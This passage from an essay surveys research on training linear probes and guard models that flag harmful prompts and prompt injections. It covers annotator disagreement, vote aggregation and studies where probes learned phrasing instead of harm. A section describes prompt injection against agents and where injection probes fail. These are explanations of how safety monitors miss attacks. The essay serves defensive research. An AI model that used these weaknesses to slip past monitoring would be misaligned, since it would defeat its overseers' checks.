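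HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that led to their decisions, which helps show whether they misread the post. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at pairs of annotators who labeled one of these 405 posts differently. In 58% of the pairs, at least half of the words that either annotator highlighted were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that the annotators had different thresholds for hate, although with three annotators per post it is hard to rule out carelessness in any single case.

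Language models have difficulty with the same texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators and reports that agreement between models and people dropped sharply on texts that divided the people. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement among humans was by far the best predictor of whether a model would agree with any one of them. This is partly arithmetic, because when people split evenly between two labels, no answer can match more than half of them. Still, a designer who replaces human annotators with a language model should expect the hard cases to remain. The model will label them anyway, and the designer may never learn that people would have disagreed.

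### Mistakes, ambiguity and values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement among annotators. Operational failures occur when annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, for instance by judging the user's message when they were asked to judge the reply. Policy ambiguity occurs when the wording allows several readings. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a history lesson may quote a slur. Value pluralism occurs when annotators understand the policy but disagree about what is harmful.

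Each source of disagreement needs a different response. Training and spot checks can reduce mistakes, and a rewritten policy can remove ambiguity, but differences in values require someone to decide whose view should count. A majority vote treats all three as noise. Ambiguity and differences in values are often hard to separate. For example, whoever rewrites the rule about slurs has to decide how much weight to give to education and how much to the people the slur insults.

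Designers could ask annotators to explain each label, but this is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's rules from the labels alone, using what they call an Annotator Policy Model. They build it as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads texts from BeaverTails and lists the words and phrases that are relevant to safety. The researchers remove near-duplicates and group related phrases, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". This leaves 483 concepts.
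2. An embedding model, which converts text into vectors, measures how similar each text is to each concept. A cutoff turns the similarities into ones (present) and zeros (absent), with about ten concepts present in an average text.
3. For each annotator, a training procedure looks for a simple rule that predicts that person's labels from the concepts.
4. The researchers compare the rules and list the concepts that one annotator's rule uses and another's doesn't.

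The rule in step 3 takes one of two forms. One is a logistic regression with no negative weights:

P(unsafe) = sigmoid(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃ + b), with every w ≥ 0

Here c is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent. This is very similar to a linear probe, except that the inputs are named concepts instead of activations. The other form is a list of conditions joined by OR, each of which may contain several concepts joined by AND. For example, under the rule "(drugs AND instructions) OR (weapon AND threat)", a text is unsafe if either part is true.

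Both forms treat a text as safe unless some concept counts against it. Oesterling and colleagues argue that people call a text unsafe because of what it contains, not because it fails to mention food or travel. Letting concepts count only against a text keeps the rules readable, but it means that no concept can lower the text's unsafety score. It would be hard to use such rules to describe an annotator who accepts questions about drug doses when the user is a nurse.

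Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on labels from five language models before they applied it to people. They summarise its accuracy as above 80%, but individual results range from 71% to 91%, with the highest for BeaverTails' original human labels. Accuracy also overstates how well a rule works when the rule labels most texts safe. For one small model, Qwen3-4B, the OR-of-ANDs rule matched 73% of the labels on BeaverTails but found only 47% of the texts the model had labelled unsafe.

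Two other tests are more encouraging. The researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered the difference from the labels. They also edited texts to remove the concepts that a rule relied on, then had the annotating model label them again. The rule's predictions matched the model's labels for most of the edited texts, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

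### What the DICES ratings reveal

DICES is a dataset of conversations in which people try to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The version that Oesterling and colleagues used has 350 conversations, each with ratings from 123 people and labels from safety experts. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's replies. For this dataset, the researchers made a separate list of concepts that includes behaviour, such as "model: changing the subject", and compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

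Some raters flagged conversations in which the user was offensive but the chatbot replied safely, which Oesterling and colleagues class as an operational failure. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without challenging an offensive remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered both kinds of reply safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover either, so the researchers class these cases as ambiguity. The fitted rules alone aren't enough to make this classification. A rater who flags a polite reply to a racist may have misread the instructions or may believe that a chatbot should not be polite to racists, and the labels would be the same.

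Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority vote within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which college-educated raters labelled unsafe and raters with less education labelled safe. With only 350 conversations and many possible rules, some such differences could arise by chance.

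### Agreement by category

An average agreement score can hide large differences between categories. In DisaBench, Kim and colleagues collected 525 responses from three language models to questions and requests about disability. Two annotators, from a group of four with experience of disability or related work, labelled each response as harmful or safe. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.31. They agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping. They agreed least on pity, where kappa was 0.09, close to chance, and on erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters), where it was 0.18.

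The annotators gave the same label to 382 of the 525 responses (73%), but given how often they chose "harmful", they would have agreed on about 61% by chance. The 74% agreement in Aegis 2.0 is hard to interpret without a similar figure for chance agreement.

Kim and colleagues argue that the harms themselves are contested, because annotators using the same guidelines agreed about physical harm but disagreed about pity. That is plausible, but the guidelines may also have been clearer about physical harm than about pity. The pity figure is also based on 11 prompts, or 33 responses, so it could easily be quite different in a larger sample.

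In DisaBench, a fifth person settled the 143 disputed responses and judged 57 of them (40%) harmful, compared with 17.5% of the agreed responses. Including the disputed responses raised the overall harm rate to 23.6%. Discarding disputed examples, as LionGuard 2 did, may therefore remove a disproportionate number of harmful ones. The final rate also depends on who settles the disputes. The fifth person had experience of testing AI systems but not of living with a disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than the annotators who had relevant experience.

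*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) reports moderate annotator agreement, a kappa of 0.55, for its dataset AIMS, whose prompts were chosen to be difficult. They came from WildGuardMix, and a set of classifiers had given each one a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. Six students placed each prompt on a four-point scale: completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful.

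Most disputes were between neighbouring levels. However, "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are neighbours on opposite sides of the safe/harmful line, so even a small difference of opinion there reverses the label.

The students' labels differed from the original WildGuardMix labels on 27.5% of prompts. They changed 15.2% of prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. When Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on each set of labels, the new labels raised its average F1 only from 0.800 to 0.811, possibly because the changes went in both directions.

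### How votes become labels

After annotators vote, the designer needs a rule for combining their votes, and this rule can move the boundary of a category without changing its definition. Of the 29,048 human-labelled items in Aegis 2.0, 10,196 have a majority for "Safe", 15,012 for "Unsafe" and 3,840 for "Needs Caution". The harmful share is 52% if "Needs Caution" counts as safe and 65% if it counts as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues counted it as safe in all their experiments and left the stricter version for later work.

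It also matters whether the designer converts labels before or after counting votes. Suppose three annotators label the same text "Safe", "Needs Caution" and "Unsafe". If the votes are counted first, there is no majority. Converting "Needs Caution" to "Safe" before counting makes the label "Safe" by two votes to one, while converting it to "Unsafe" makes the label "Unsafe" by the same margin.

Votes can also split between harms. Imagine that ten annotators read an insulting message about someone's religion. Five label it harassment, four label it hate and one labels it safe. Nine of the ten consider it harmful, but the training label depends on the rule:

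| Rule | Harassment | Hate | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the harms, then take a majority | – | – | 1 |
| Require a majority for each category | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose the category with the most votes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accept any category with at least three votes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep the shares of the votes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Under the second rule, neither category has more than half the votes, so a message that 90% of annotators consider harmful becomes a negative example for both. Splitting one harmful category into two can therefore turn a positive example into a negative one without any annotator changing their mind. Aegis 2.0 (Ghosh et al.) avoids this problem for its safe/unsafe label by converting every harm category to "Unsafe" before counting votes.

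For some posts in HateXplain, two annotators chose "offensive" and one chose "hate speech". All three saw harm, but a hate probe trained on the majority labels would treat these posts as negative examples.

The effect on a difference-of-means probe is easy to calculate. Let d₀ be the direction before the error, and suppose that messages of this kind then make up a share ε of the comparison class. If the harmful class stays the same, the new direction is

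d = d₀ − ε(m_split − m_comparison)

where m_split is the average activation of the split-vote messages and m_comparison is the average of the correctly labelled harmless ones. The probe direction turns away from whatever distinguishes the split-vote messages from ordinary text. Some of that is probably what hate and harassment have in common, so the probe could become worse at detecting clear cases too.

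### What designers can do about disagreement

A clearer policy, with one sentence about changing the subject and another about follow-up questions, might have settled many disputes in DICES. But Oesterling and colleagues have not yet tested whether revisions based on their method increase agreement. Ferrao and colleagues had annotators practise on 30 shared prompts before finalising the guidelines, and agreement on borderline prompts was still moderate. A more detailed policy doesn't necessarily help the monitor directly either. When Ghosh and colleagues put full category descriptions in their guard model's prompt, the model did no better on average than with a longer list of category names.

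A middle label such as "Needs Caution" lets annotators record uncertainty and lets developers decide later how to treat those cases. A game company might allow dark humour that a bank would block. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label shows that this flexibility can be useful when developers know which policy applies. But a middle label adds a second boundary, so annotators can disagree about where caution begins as well as where harm begins. Muhumuza and colleagues propose replacing the choice between "hate" and "offensive" with a scale from 1 to 5, which they predict would reduce disagreement. AIMS used a scale, but it still needed a cutoff to produce training labels.

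Soft labels keep the votes as proportions. If nine of ten annotators call a text harmful, its label is 0.9 instead of 1. A logistic-regression probe can use such labels without any change to its design. For a label q and a predicted probability p, training minimises

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. A difference-of-means probe can use them as weights, so that the text counts 0.9 towards the average of the harmful class and 0.1 towards that of the comparison class. In the ten-annotator example, the hate probe would learn from a label of 0.4 instead of 0, although it would still not flag the message at a threshold of 0.5.

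*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that annotators' vote shares are a better estimate of how likely each label is than the majority label alone. The evidence for training on vote shares, known as soft labels, is mixed. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), models trained on soft labels matched the annotators' vote shares more closely than models trained on majority labels, with a KL divergence (a measure of mismatch, 0 for identical distributions) of 0.356 compared with 0.575. But on HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues found that accuracy was 69% with either kind of label. On posts that split the annotators between hate and offensive, accuracy was 60.5% with soft labels and 59.5% with majority labels, which is not a significant difference.

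Accuracy may be the wrong measure here, since it checks each prediction against a single correct label and gives no credit for predicting that annotators will disagree. Soft labels did make the model slightly less confident when it was wrong about these posts, with average confidence falling from 0.71 to 0.65. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that models trained on soft labels were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency model at identifying the comments that divided annotators, with an AUROC 0.01 to 0.08 higher.

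Soft labels also need enough votes to be precise. If two of three annotators call a text harmful, the estimated share of people who would call it harmful is 67%, but the standard error is about 27 percentage points. With 123 raters, as in DICES, it would be about 4 points. Few safety datasets have nearly that many raters per item, which may help explain why published probes or guard models trained on soft safety labels are hard to find. Muhumuza and colleagues used BERT, a small language model from 2018, so it is unclear how far their results apply to probes on larger models.

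Another option is to model each annotator or group separately. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a version of their classifier with a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged the outputs. Confidence on mistaken hate/offensive decisions fell to 0.50, which would make it easier to send such posts to a human reviewer. Accuracy on disputed posts also fell, from 58% to 55%. Averaging may be part of the reason, because it can cancel out minority views that the separate outputs learned. They did not test "jury learning", in which developers choose how much weight each group gets. Li and colleagues had more success modelling individuals. Fitting safety models to each person's ratings significantly improved predictions of that person's judgements.

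The main argument for separate models is that averages hide minority views. For most demographic groups in DICES, there were rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding these rules to the majority's, so that any group's objection is enough to flag a conversation. Since the added rules can only create more flags, this would protect minorities who see more harm than the majority does, but not those whose ordinary speech the majority mistakes for abuse. It would probably also raise the false-positive rate.

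Demographic groups may also be too coarse to capture these differences. In PluriHarms, features of the prompt explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% on their own and 7% in combination with each other. Brown and colleagues found that three language models agreed with men and women, white and non-white annotators, and people with and without degrees at similar rates. The differences were about five percentage points at most, and their direction changed between datasets. They conclude that designers who use language models as annotators need not worry much about under-representing particular groups.

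That conclusion is reasonable for the tasks they studied, which were toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, but it may not apply to harms that mainly affect a small group. When Kim and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation endpoint on the DisaBench responses, it flagged 1% of those their annotators had labelled harmful. Much of this failure comes from the endpoint's categories, which don't include pity or bad advice.

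## What the harmful class is compared with

After annotators label the harmful examples, the designer still has to choose the harmless ones. As the cyanide example showed, this choice shapes the concept a probe learns as much as the choice of harmful examples does. If every harmful example is a question and every harmless one is a command, the probe can get a perfect score by detecting questions.

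A probe can learn to separate harmful from harmless prompts by a difference as small as a punctuation mark. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) trained probes on 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench and general-purpose instructions from Alpaca. End punctuation alone was nearly enough to tell the two datasets apart, so Llorente-Saguer removed it before training. Differences in topic, phrasing, length and format are harder to remove.

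### Splitting the probe direction in two

Let H be the average activation of the harmful class and C that of the comparison class. Now imagine a third set of requests, which match the harmful ones in topic, phrasing, length and format but ask for something harmless. These are near-misses, and N is their average activation. Adding and subtracting N splits the difference-of-means direction into two parts:

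d = H − C = (H − N) + (N − C) = h + s

The harm part, h, is what distinguishes harmful requests from near-misses, and the style part, s, is everything that distinguishes near-misses from the comparison class the designer used. The probe direction contains both parts in full, and nothing in the training data shows that either is irrelevant.

Suppose that a model has two activation entries, one that rises when a text is a how-to question and one that rises with harm.

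| Requests | Average activations |
|---|---|
| Harmful questions (H) | (6, 3) |
| Ordinary instructions (C) | (1, 1) |
| Harmless how-to questions (N) | (6, 1) |

Then h = (0, 2), s = (5, 0) and d = (5, 2). The average harmful question scores 36 and the average ordinary instruction scores 7. With the threshold halfway, at 21.5, the probe looks excellent on its training data. But because the style part of d is large, the probe also flags the average harmless question, which scores 32, and passes a harmful request phrased as an instruction (1, 3), which scores only 11.

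Adding near-misses to the comparison class shrinks the style part. If they make up a share α of that class, the direction becomes

d = h + (1 − α)s

and the average near-miss falls below the halfway threshold only if (1 − α)|s| < |h|, where |s| is the length of the vector s. Here |s| is 5 and |h| is 2, so near-misses would have to make up more than 60% of the comparison class. Logistic regression can manage with far fewer because it fits individual examples instead of averages. The first entry is the same for harmful and harmless questions, so only the second can tell them apart.

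### The "False Sense of Security" experiments

The best-known evidence that probes learn style comes from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest gap between two classes, and its input was the last layer's activations at the last token of the prompt.

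The harmful prompts came from seven public datasets, including AdvBench, HarmBench, BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions. The harmless ones came from two sets of instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, and two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions. Each probe was trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes' accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two datasets was consistently above 98%.

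In the harder test, Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then applied them to datasets not used in training. Accuracy is the share of prompts the probe labels harmless on Dolly, which contains only harmless prompts, and the share it flags as harmful on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
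|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-3-4b | ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8% | 90.6% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

Probes on larger models did no better. One probe, on Gemma-3-27b, flagged none of the HarmBench prompts. Random guessing would have flagged about half, so the probes were confidently classifying unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless.

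Wang and colleagues then ran four experiments to find out what the probes had learned. They first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, on the same datasets. Its accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so a classifier could do well on these datasets without understanding harm. This doesn't prove that the probes used the same words.

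Next, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A good probe should classify these cleaned prompts as harmless. The Gemma-3-4b probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca classified only 24.4% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts as harmless, although it had been 99.0% accurate on the original data. Across three models and four harmful datasets, the share ranged from 8% to 37%.

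GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts. The Gemma-3-4b probe now classified 82.7% of them as harmless, the Llama probe 96.0%, and the Qwen probe 99.8%. The prompts' meaning was harmless before and after paraphrasing, so their original wording must have caused most of the false alarms.

The last experiment used XSTest, a test set that includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

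### Did the probes have any reason to ignore form?

That conclusion fits these probes well. Wang and colleagues also claim more broadly that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because the failure persisted when they changed the classifier, the layer or the type of model. For instance, a logistic regression and a small neural network passed only about 23% to 30% of the cleaned prompts. But all these variants used the same kind of comparison class. It contained no harmless requests deliberately written in the same form as the harmful ones, so nothing in training penalised a probe for treating that form as a sign of harm.

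The comparison class may also explain much of the fall on HarmBench and AdvBench. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions. A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca could learn to label questions harmful and instructions harmless. It would then label AdvBench's harmful instructions harmless, as the probe in the worked example does.

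Llorente-Saguer's probes had less chance to learn this shortcut because both training sets contained instructions. With 100 examples from each, the difference of means reached an average AUROC of 0.975 across 12 small models. The test data included HarmBench and two other datasets that the probes had not seen. This result is much better, but it is only loosely comparable because Llorente-Saguer pooled activations over the whole prompt and measured ranking, while Wang and colleagues read one token and used a fixed threshold. A probe can rank the examples in a new dataset well even if all their scores have shifted below the old threshold.

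The results on cleaned prompts also suggest that the Gemma probe responded to more than form. A probe that responded only to form would have flagged nearly all the cleaned prompts, but this one passed about a quarter of them. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would have helped test whether probes tend to classify GPT-4o's paraphrases as harmless whatever they ask for. If so, the recovery to 82.7% comes partly from GPT-4o's writing style.

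The models contain better information than these probes extracted. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. A better-trained probe might therefore find a more useful signal in the same activations, though a model's ability to answer a question doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can detect the answer before the model gives it.

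### Testing probes on matched pairs

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this kind of probe on harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests. The training data was again 100 prompts each from AdvBench and Alpaca, and the probe was a difference of means, fitted separately to five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The probes separated other AdvBench prompts from the harmless half of XSTest with an AUROC of at least 0.996.

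Schwarz then applied the probes to 70 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair had the same topic and a similar form, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. A pair might contrast deploying malware with analysing it during an authorised investigation. The AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. At thresholds Schwarz had chosen to catch about 95% of AdvBench-style prompts, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

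Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher 83% to 93% of the time, so the probes detected some of the difference. But topics have different baseline scores. Suppose a harmful malware request scores 12 and its harmless partner 10, while a harmful forgery request scores 8 and its partner 6. The harmful request scores higher in each pair, but any threshold low enough to catch the forgery request also flags the harmless malware request.

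Changing the classifier without changing the training data mostly replaced false positives with false negatives. Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. This supports the view that the comparison class was a large part of the problem.

Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 40% to 80% in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different thresholds and methods of reading activations, which may explain some of the gap. Another possible cause is that many XSTest prompts are questions, while the harmful prompts in Schwarz's training data were instructions. Whatever the cause, a probe that does well on one set of tricky harmless prompts can fail badly on another.

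When Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs instead, the AUROC on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 in the three models tested. Classifiers trained on the 70 pairs also reached 0.93 to 0.98 on two other collections. However, with the same training, simple classifiers that counted words or short strings of characters reached about 0.95 on held-out pairs, and adding activations did not clearly improve them. Language models wrote the pairs and may have phrased harmful and harmless requests slightly differently, so matching the pairs may have removed one shortcut but left another.

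An intermediate approach used a broader collection of 4,082 requests, with 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. Schwarz combined it with a method that reduces the influence of directions in which activations generally vary a lot. With thresholds set on this collection, two versions of the method caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. That is a large improvement without training on the pairs, but the prompt format and the way of pooling activations also changed, so it is unclear how much the broader comparison class contributed.

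*The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of malicious-intent probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. This is well below chance, so the remaining text must have led the probes to usually score harmful prompts lower than harmless ones. In a pilot study, training on pairs of prompts with the same vocabulary but different intent made the probes more robust.

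### Adding near-misses to the training data

Kale and Vishwanath (2026) provide the clearest test of what near-misses change, because they added one kind of near-miss at a time. Their paper, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent reads. Researchers often train injection probes on recordings of attacked agents. The harmful class is the moments just after the agent reads an injection, and the comparison class is other moments in the same conversations.

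This comparison class allows a shortcut, because injections in the simulated tasks arrive at predictable points and usually make the text longer. A classifier given only seven numbers, describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model.

Kale and Vishwanath created two kinds of near-miss. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the injection's formatting, such as a block of text addressed to the agent, but contains a harmless notice. Across six open models, the standard probe flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes. A logistic-regression probe trained with both kinds flagged 17% of the clean twins and 11% of the look-alikes. These figures are for new tasks in the applications used for training.

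Kale and Vishwanath also held the classifier fixed and varied only the training data. Their test included harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, which never appeared in training.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| Plus clean moments from other points | 45% | 94% | 80% |
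| Plus clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Plus look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Plus clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Adding clean twins mostly stopped the probe from relying on position, and adding look-alikes mostly stopped it from relying on formatting. Adding the same number of harmless moments from other points in the conversation helped much less than adding clean twins. The added harmless examples therefore need to share with the harmful ones the feature that the probe should ignore.

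Look-alikes can also be a small part of the training data. Each model had roughly 450 to 580 of them, compared with more than 12,000 ordinary negative examples. By the formula above, that few look-alikes would barely change a difference-of-means direction, so it probably mattered that the classifier was a logistic regression.

The benefit only partly carried over to other styles of injection. All the look-alikes in training copied one style. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices in two other styles, the new probe still flagged 49% of them, compared with 92% for the same probe trained on standard data. They suggest adding look-alikes in every style, which is sensible, but designers can only include the styles they know about.

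Training on near-misses also lowered the probe's scores overall in applications that were absent from training. The probe still flagged few clean twins and look-alikes, but at the default threshold it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, while the standard probe caught 95%.

The threshold determined which probe caught more of the attacks that had fooled the agent. With a threshold set on ordinary traffic from the training applications, the new probe caught 82% and the standard probe 80%. With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the new probe caught 74% and the standard probe 87%. The second threshold was high enough that both probes left most clean twins unflagged, so training on clean twins helped less. The case for training on near-misses is therefore strongest where harmless requests that resemble attacks are common, and a designer with mostly ordinary traffic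 might reasonably prefer the standard probe.

### One kind of near-miss does not cover the others

Tsatsos's study of whether probes still work after a change of model also tests near-misses, because Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, whose harmless prompts share alarming words with its 200 harmful ones. A word like "kill" appears in both classes, so it can't separate them by itself. When Tsatsos held out each type of prompt in turn, the probes on four base models reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93. The best text-only classifier reached 0.73, which shows that the probes had learned more than keywords.

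The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, another collection of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier, and the margin for the Llama model was only 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

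Training on XSTest taught the probes not to flag alarming words in the constructions XSTest uses, such as figures of speech and questions about computer processes. OR-Bench's harmless prompts are built differently. Some of them may also be borderline, since the benchmark uses automatic moderation to label them, so the true false-positive rate could be somewhat lower than 29% to 42%.

The probes still ranked prompts about as well after a later model replaced the base model, with AUROC changing by at most 0.053 on either test set. But on the later models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmless-but-alarming prompts at the old threshold. A designer who reuses a probe should therefore reset its threshold using harmless-but-alarming prompts as well as ordinary requests.

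Deception researchers match the two classes more closely by giving a model instructions that differ only in whether it should be honest or dishonest. Harmful requests are harder to match this way, because changing what someone asks for usually changes the words too.

### Naming the category

If examples can teach a probe the wrong concept, it may help to name the intended one in the prompt of the model the probe reads. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after each user's message and trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of that instruction. One version asked the model to start its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another used the meaningless labels A and B, and a third only told the model to read the message carefully.

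David and Fomin tested three models on nine datasets of harmful prompts, jailbreaks and injections. They left each dataset out of training in turn and ranked its malicious prompts against the same pool of harmless ones. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, relative to a probe without any added instruction.

| Added instruction | AUROC: Llama | AUROC: Qwen | AUROC: Gemma | Recall at 1% false positives: Llama | Recall: Qwen | Recall: Gemma |
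|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

Asking for a classification improved the AUROC by up to about 4 points. In Llama and Gemma, the labels A and B performed within a point of "malicious" and "benign". Qwen gained less from either pair, partly because its probe was already good without them.

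Every version of the probe trained on the same examples, with the same harmful and harmless labels. When the instruction calls the categories A and B, it gives the model no hint about what they mean, so the probe has to learn the whole concept from the examples. Adding the real names made almost no difference to ranking. A category's name therefore does much less than its examples to define it for a probe, and is unlikely to make up for a badly chosen comparison class.

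Names can still be useful without examples. Guard models rely on names and definitions in their prompts, and Wang and colleagues' models classified easy datasets well when asked directly. "Malicious" and "benign" are also very broad. A more detailed definition, such as one that distinguishes chemistry education from weapon synthesis, might help a probe more.

It is unclear why A and B help at all. David and Fomin suggest that asking for any classification may make the input's properties easier to read, or may activate what the model learned in safety training. Not every arbitrary question helped. Asking Llama to classify the text's grammar raised the AUROC by 2.0 points, but asking about length lowered it by 1.6.

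Category names mattered more when David and Fomin allowed only 1% false positives. For Llama, using the real names raised recall by 19.6 points, while using A and B lowered it by 8.4. On HarmBench, an extreme case, AUROC was almost the same with A and B (0.90) as with the real names (0.91), but recall was 4.5% with A and B and 44.8% with the real names.

A few harmless prompts with very high scores can cause such a gap by pushing the strict threshold above the scores of most harmful prompts. The real names may help the model distinguish those harmless prompts from malicious ones, but David and Fomin did not test this explanation. They also warn that recall at a single strict threshold is noisy, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

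The common pool came from ordinary chats and instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether named categories reduce false alarms on harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones. David and Fomin still recommend using the categories' real names, since monitors usually run at low false-positive rates and a few extra words add almost no overhead. They advise keeping the categories broad because, in a preliminary test, instructions tailored to particular benchmarks worked less well on other kinds of input.

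## What merging several harms under one label does

A designer can label examples of hacking, fraud, drug-making and threats all as "harmful" and train one probe on them. The probe then uses a single direction to detect all four harms. How well it detects each one depends on how similar the harms are in the model's activations and how many examples of each the designer collected.

### The direction of a merged class

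For a difference-of-means probe, the effect of merging follows from the definition. Let rᵢ be the share of the harmful class that belongs to harm i, mᵢ the average activation of those examples, and C the average activation of the comparison class. The shares add up to 1, so C can go inside the sum:

d = (r₁m₁ + … + r_K m_K) − C = r₁(m₁ − C) + … + r_K(m_K − C)

Each bracket is the direction dᵢ that a probe would have if the designer trained it on harm i alone, with the same comparison class. Therefore

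d = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + r_K d_K

The merged direction is the average of the category directions dᵢ, weighted by each category's share of the examples. The dᵢ are not normalized, so a harm whose activations lie far from the comparison class affects the average more than its share suggests. The rule holds only if the comparison class stays fixed. If the designer adds harmless security questions to that class while merging the labels, every dᵢ changes too.

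To see what this does to detection, suppose that each harm's average activation differs from the comparison average by

mᵢ − C = s + 2eᵢ

All the harms have s in common, while eᵢ belongs to harm i only. These vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. (This s is not the style part from the earlier example, although a writing style common to all the harmful texts would be part of it.) Individual texts scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The scores of each harm then follow a bell curve, so AUROC = Φ(separation / √2) as before, where

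separation = d·(s + 2eᵢ) / |d|

A probe trained on hacking alone has the direction d = s + 2e₁, with length √5. Its separation on hacking is 5/√5 = 2.24, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. Fraud shares only s with this direction, so its separation is 1/√5 = 0.45 and its AUROC is 0.62.

If the designer merges the four harms in equal numbers, each specific part shrinks to a quarter of its length and the shared part stays the same. The direction is s + 0.5(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄), with length √2. Each of the four harms now has a separation of 2/√2 = 1.41 and an AUROC of 0.84. A fifth harm absent from training, such as stalking, has a separation of 1/√2 = 0.71 and an AUROC of 0.69.

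Real collections are rarely this balanced. If hacking makes up 70% of the examples and the other three harms 10% each, the direction is s + 1.4e₁ + 0.2(e₂ + e₃ + e₄). The table gives the AUROC for all three cases, with recall at a 1% false-positive rate in brackets.

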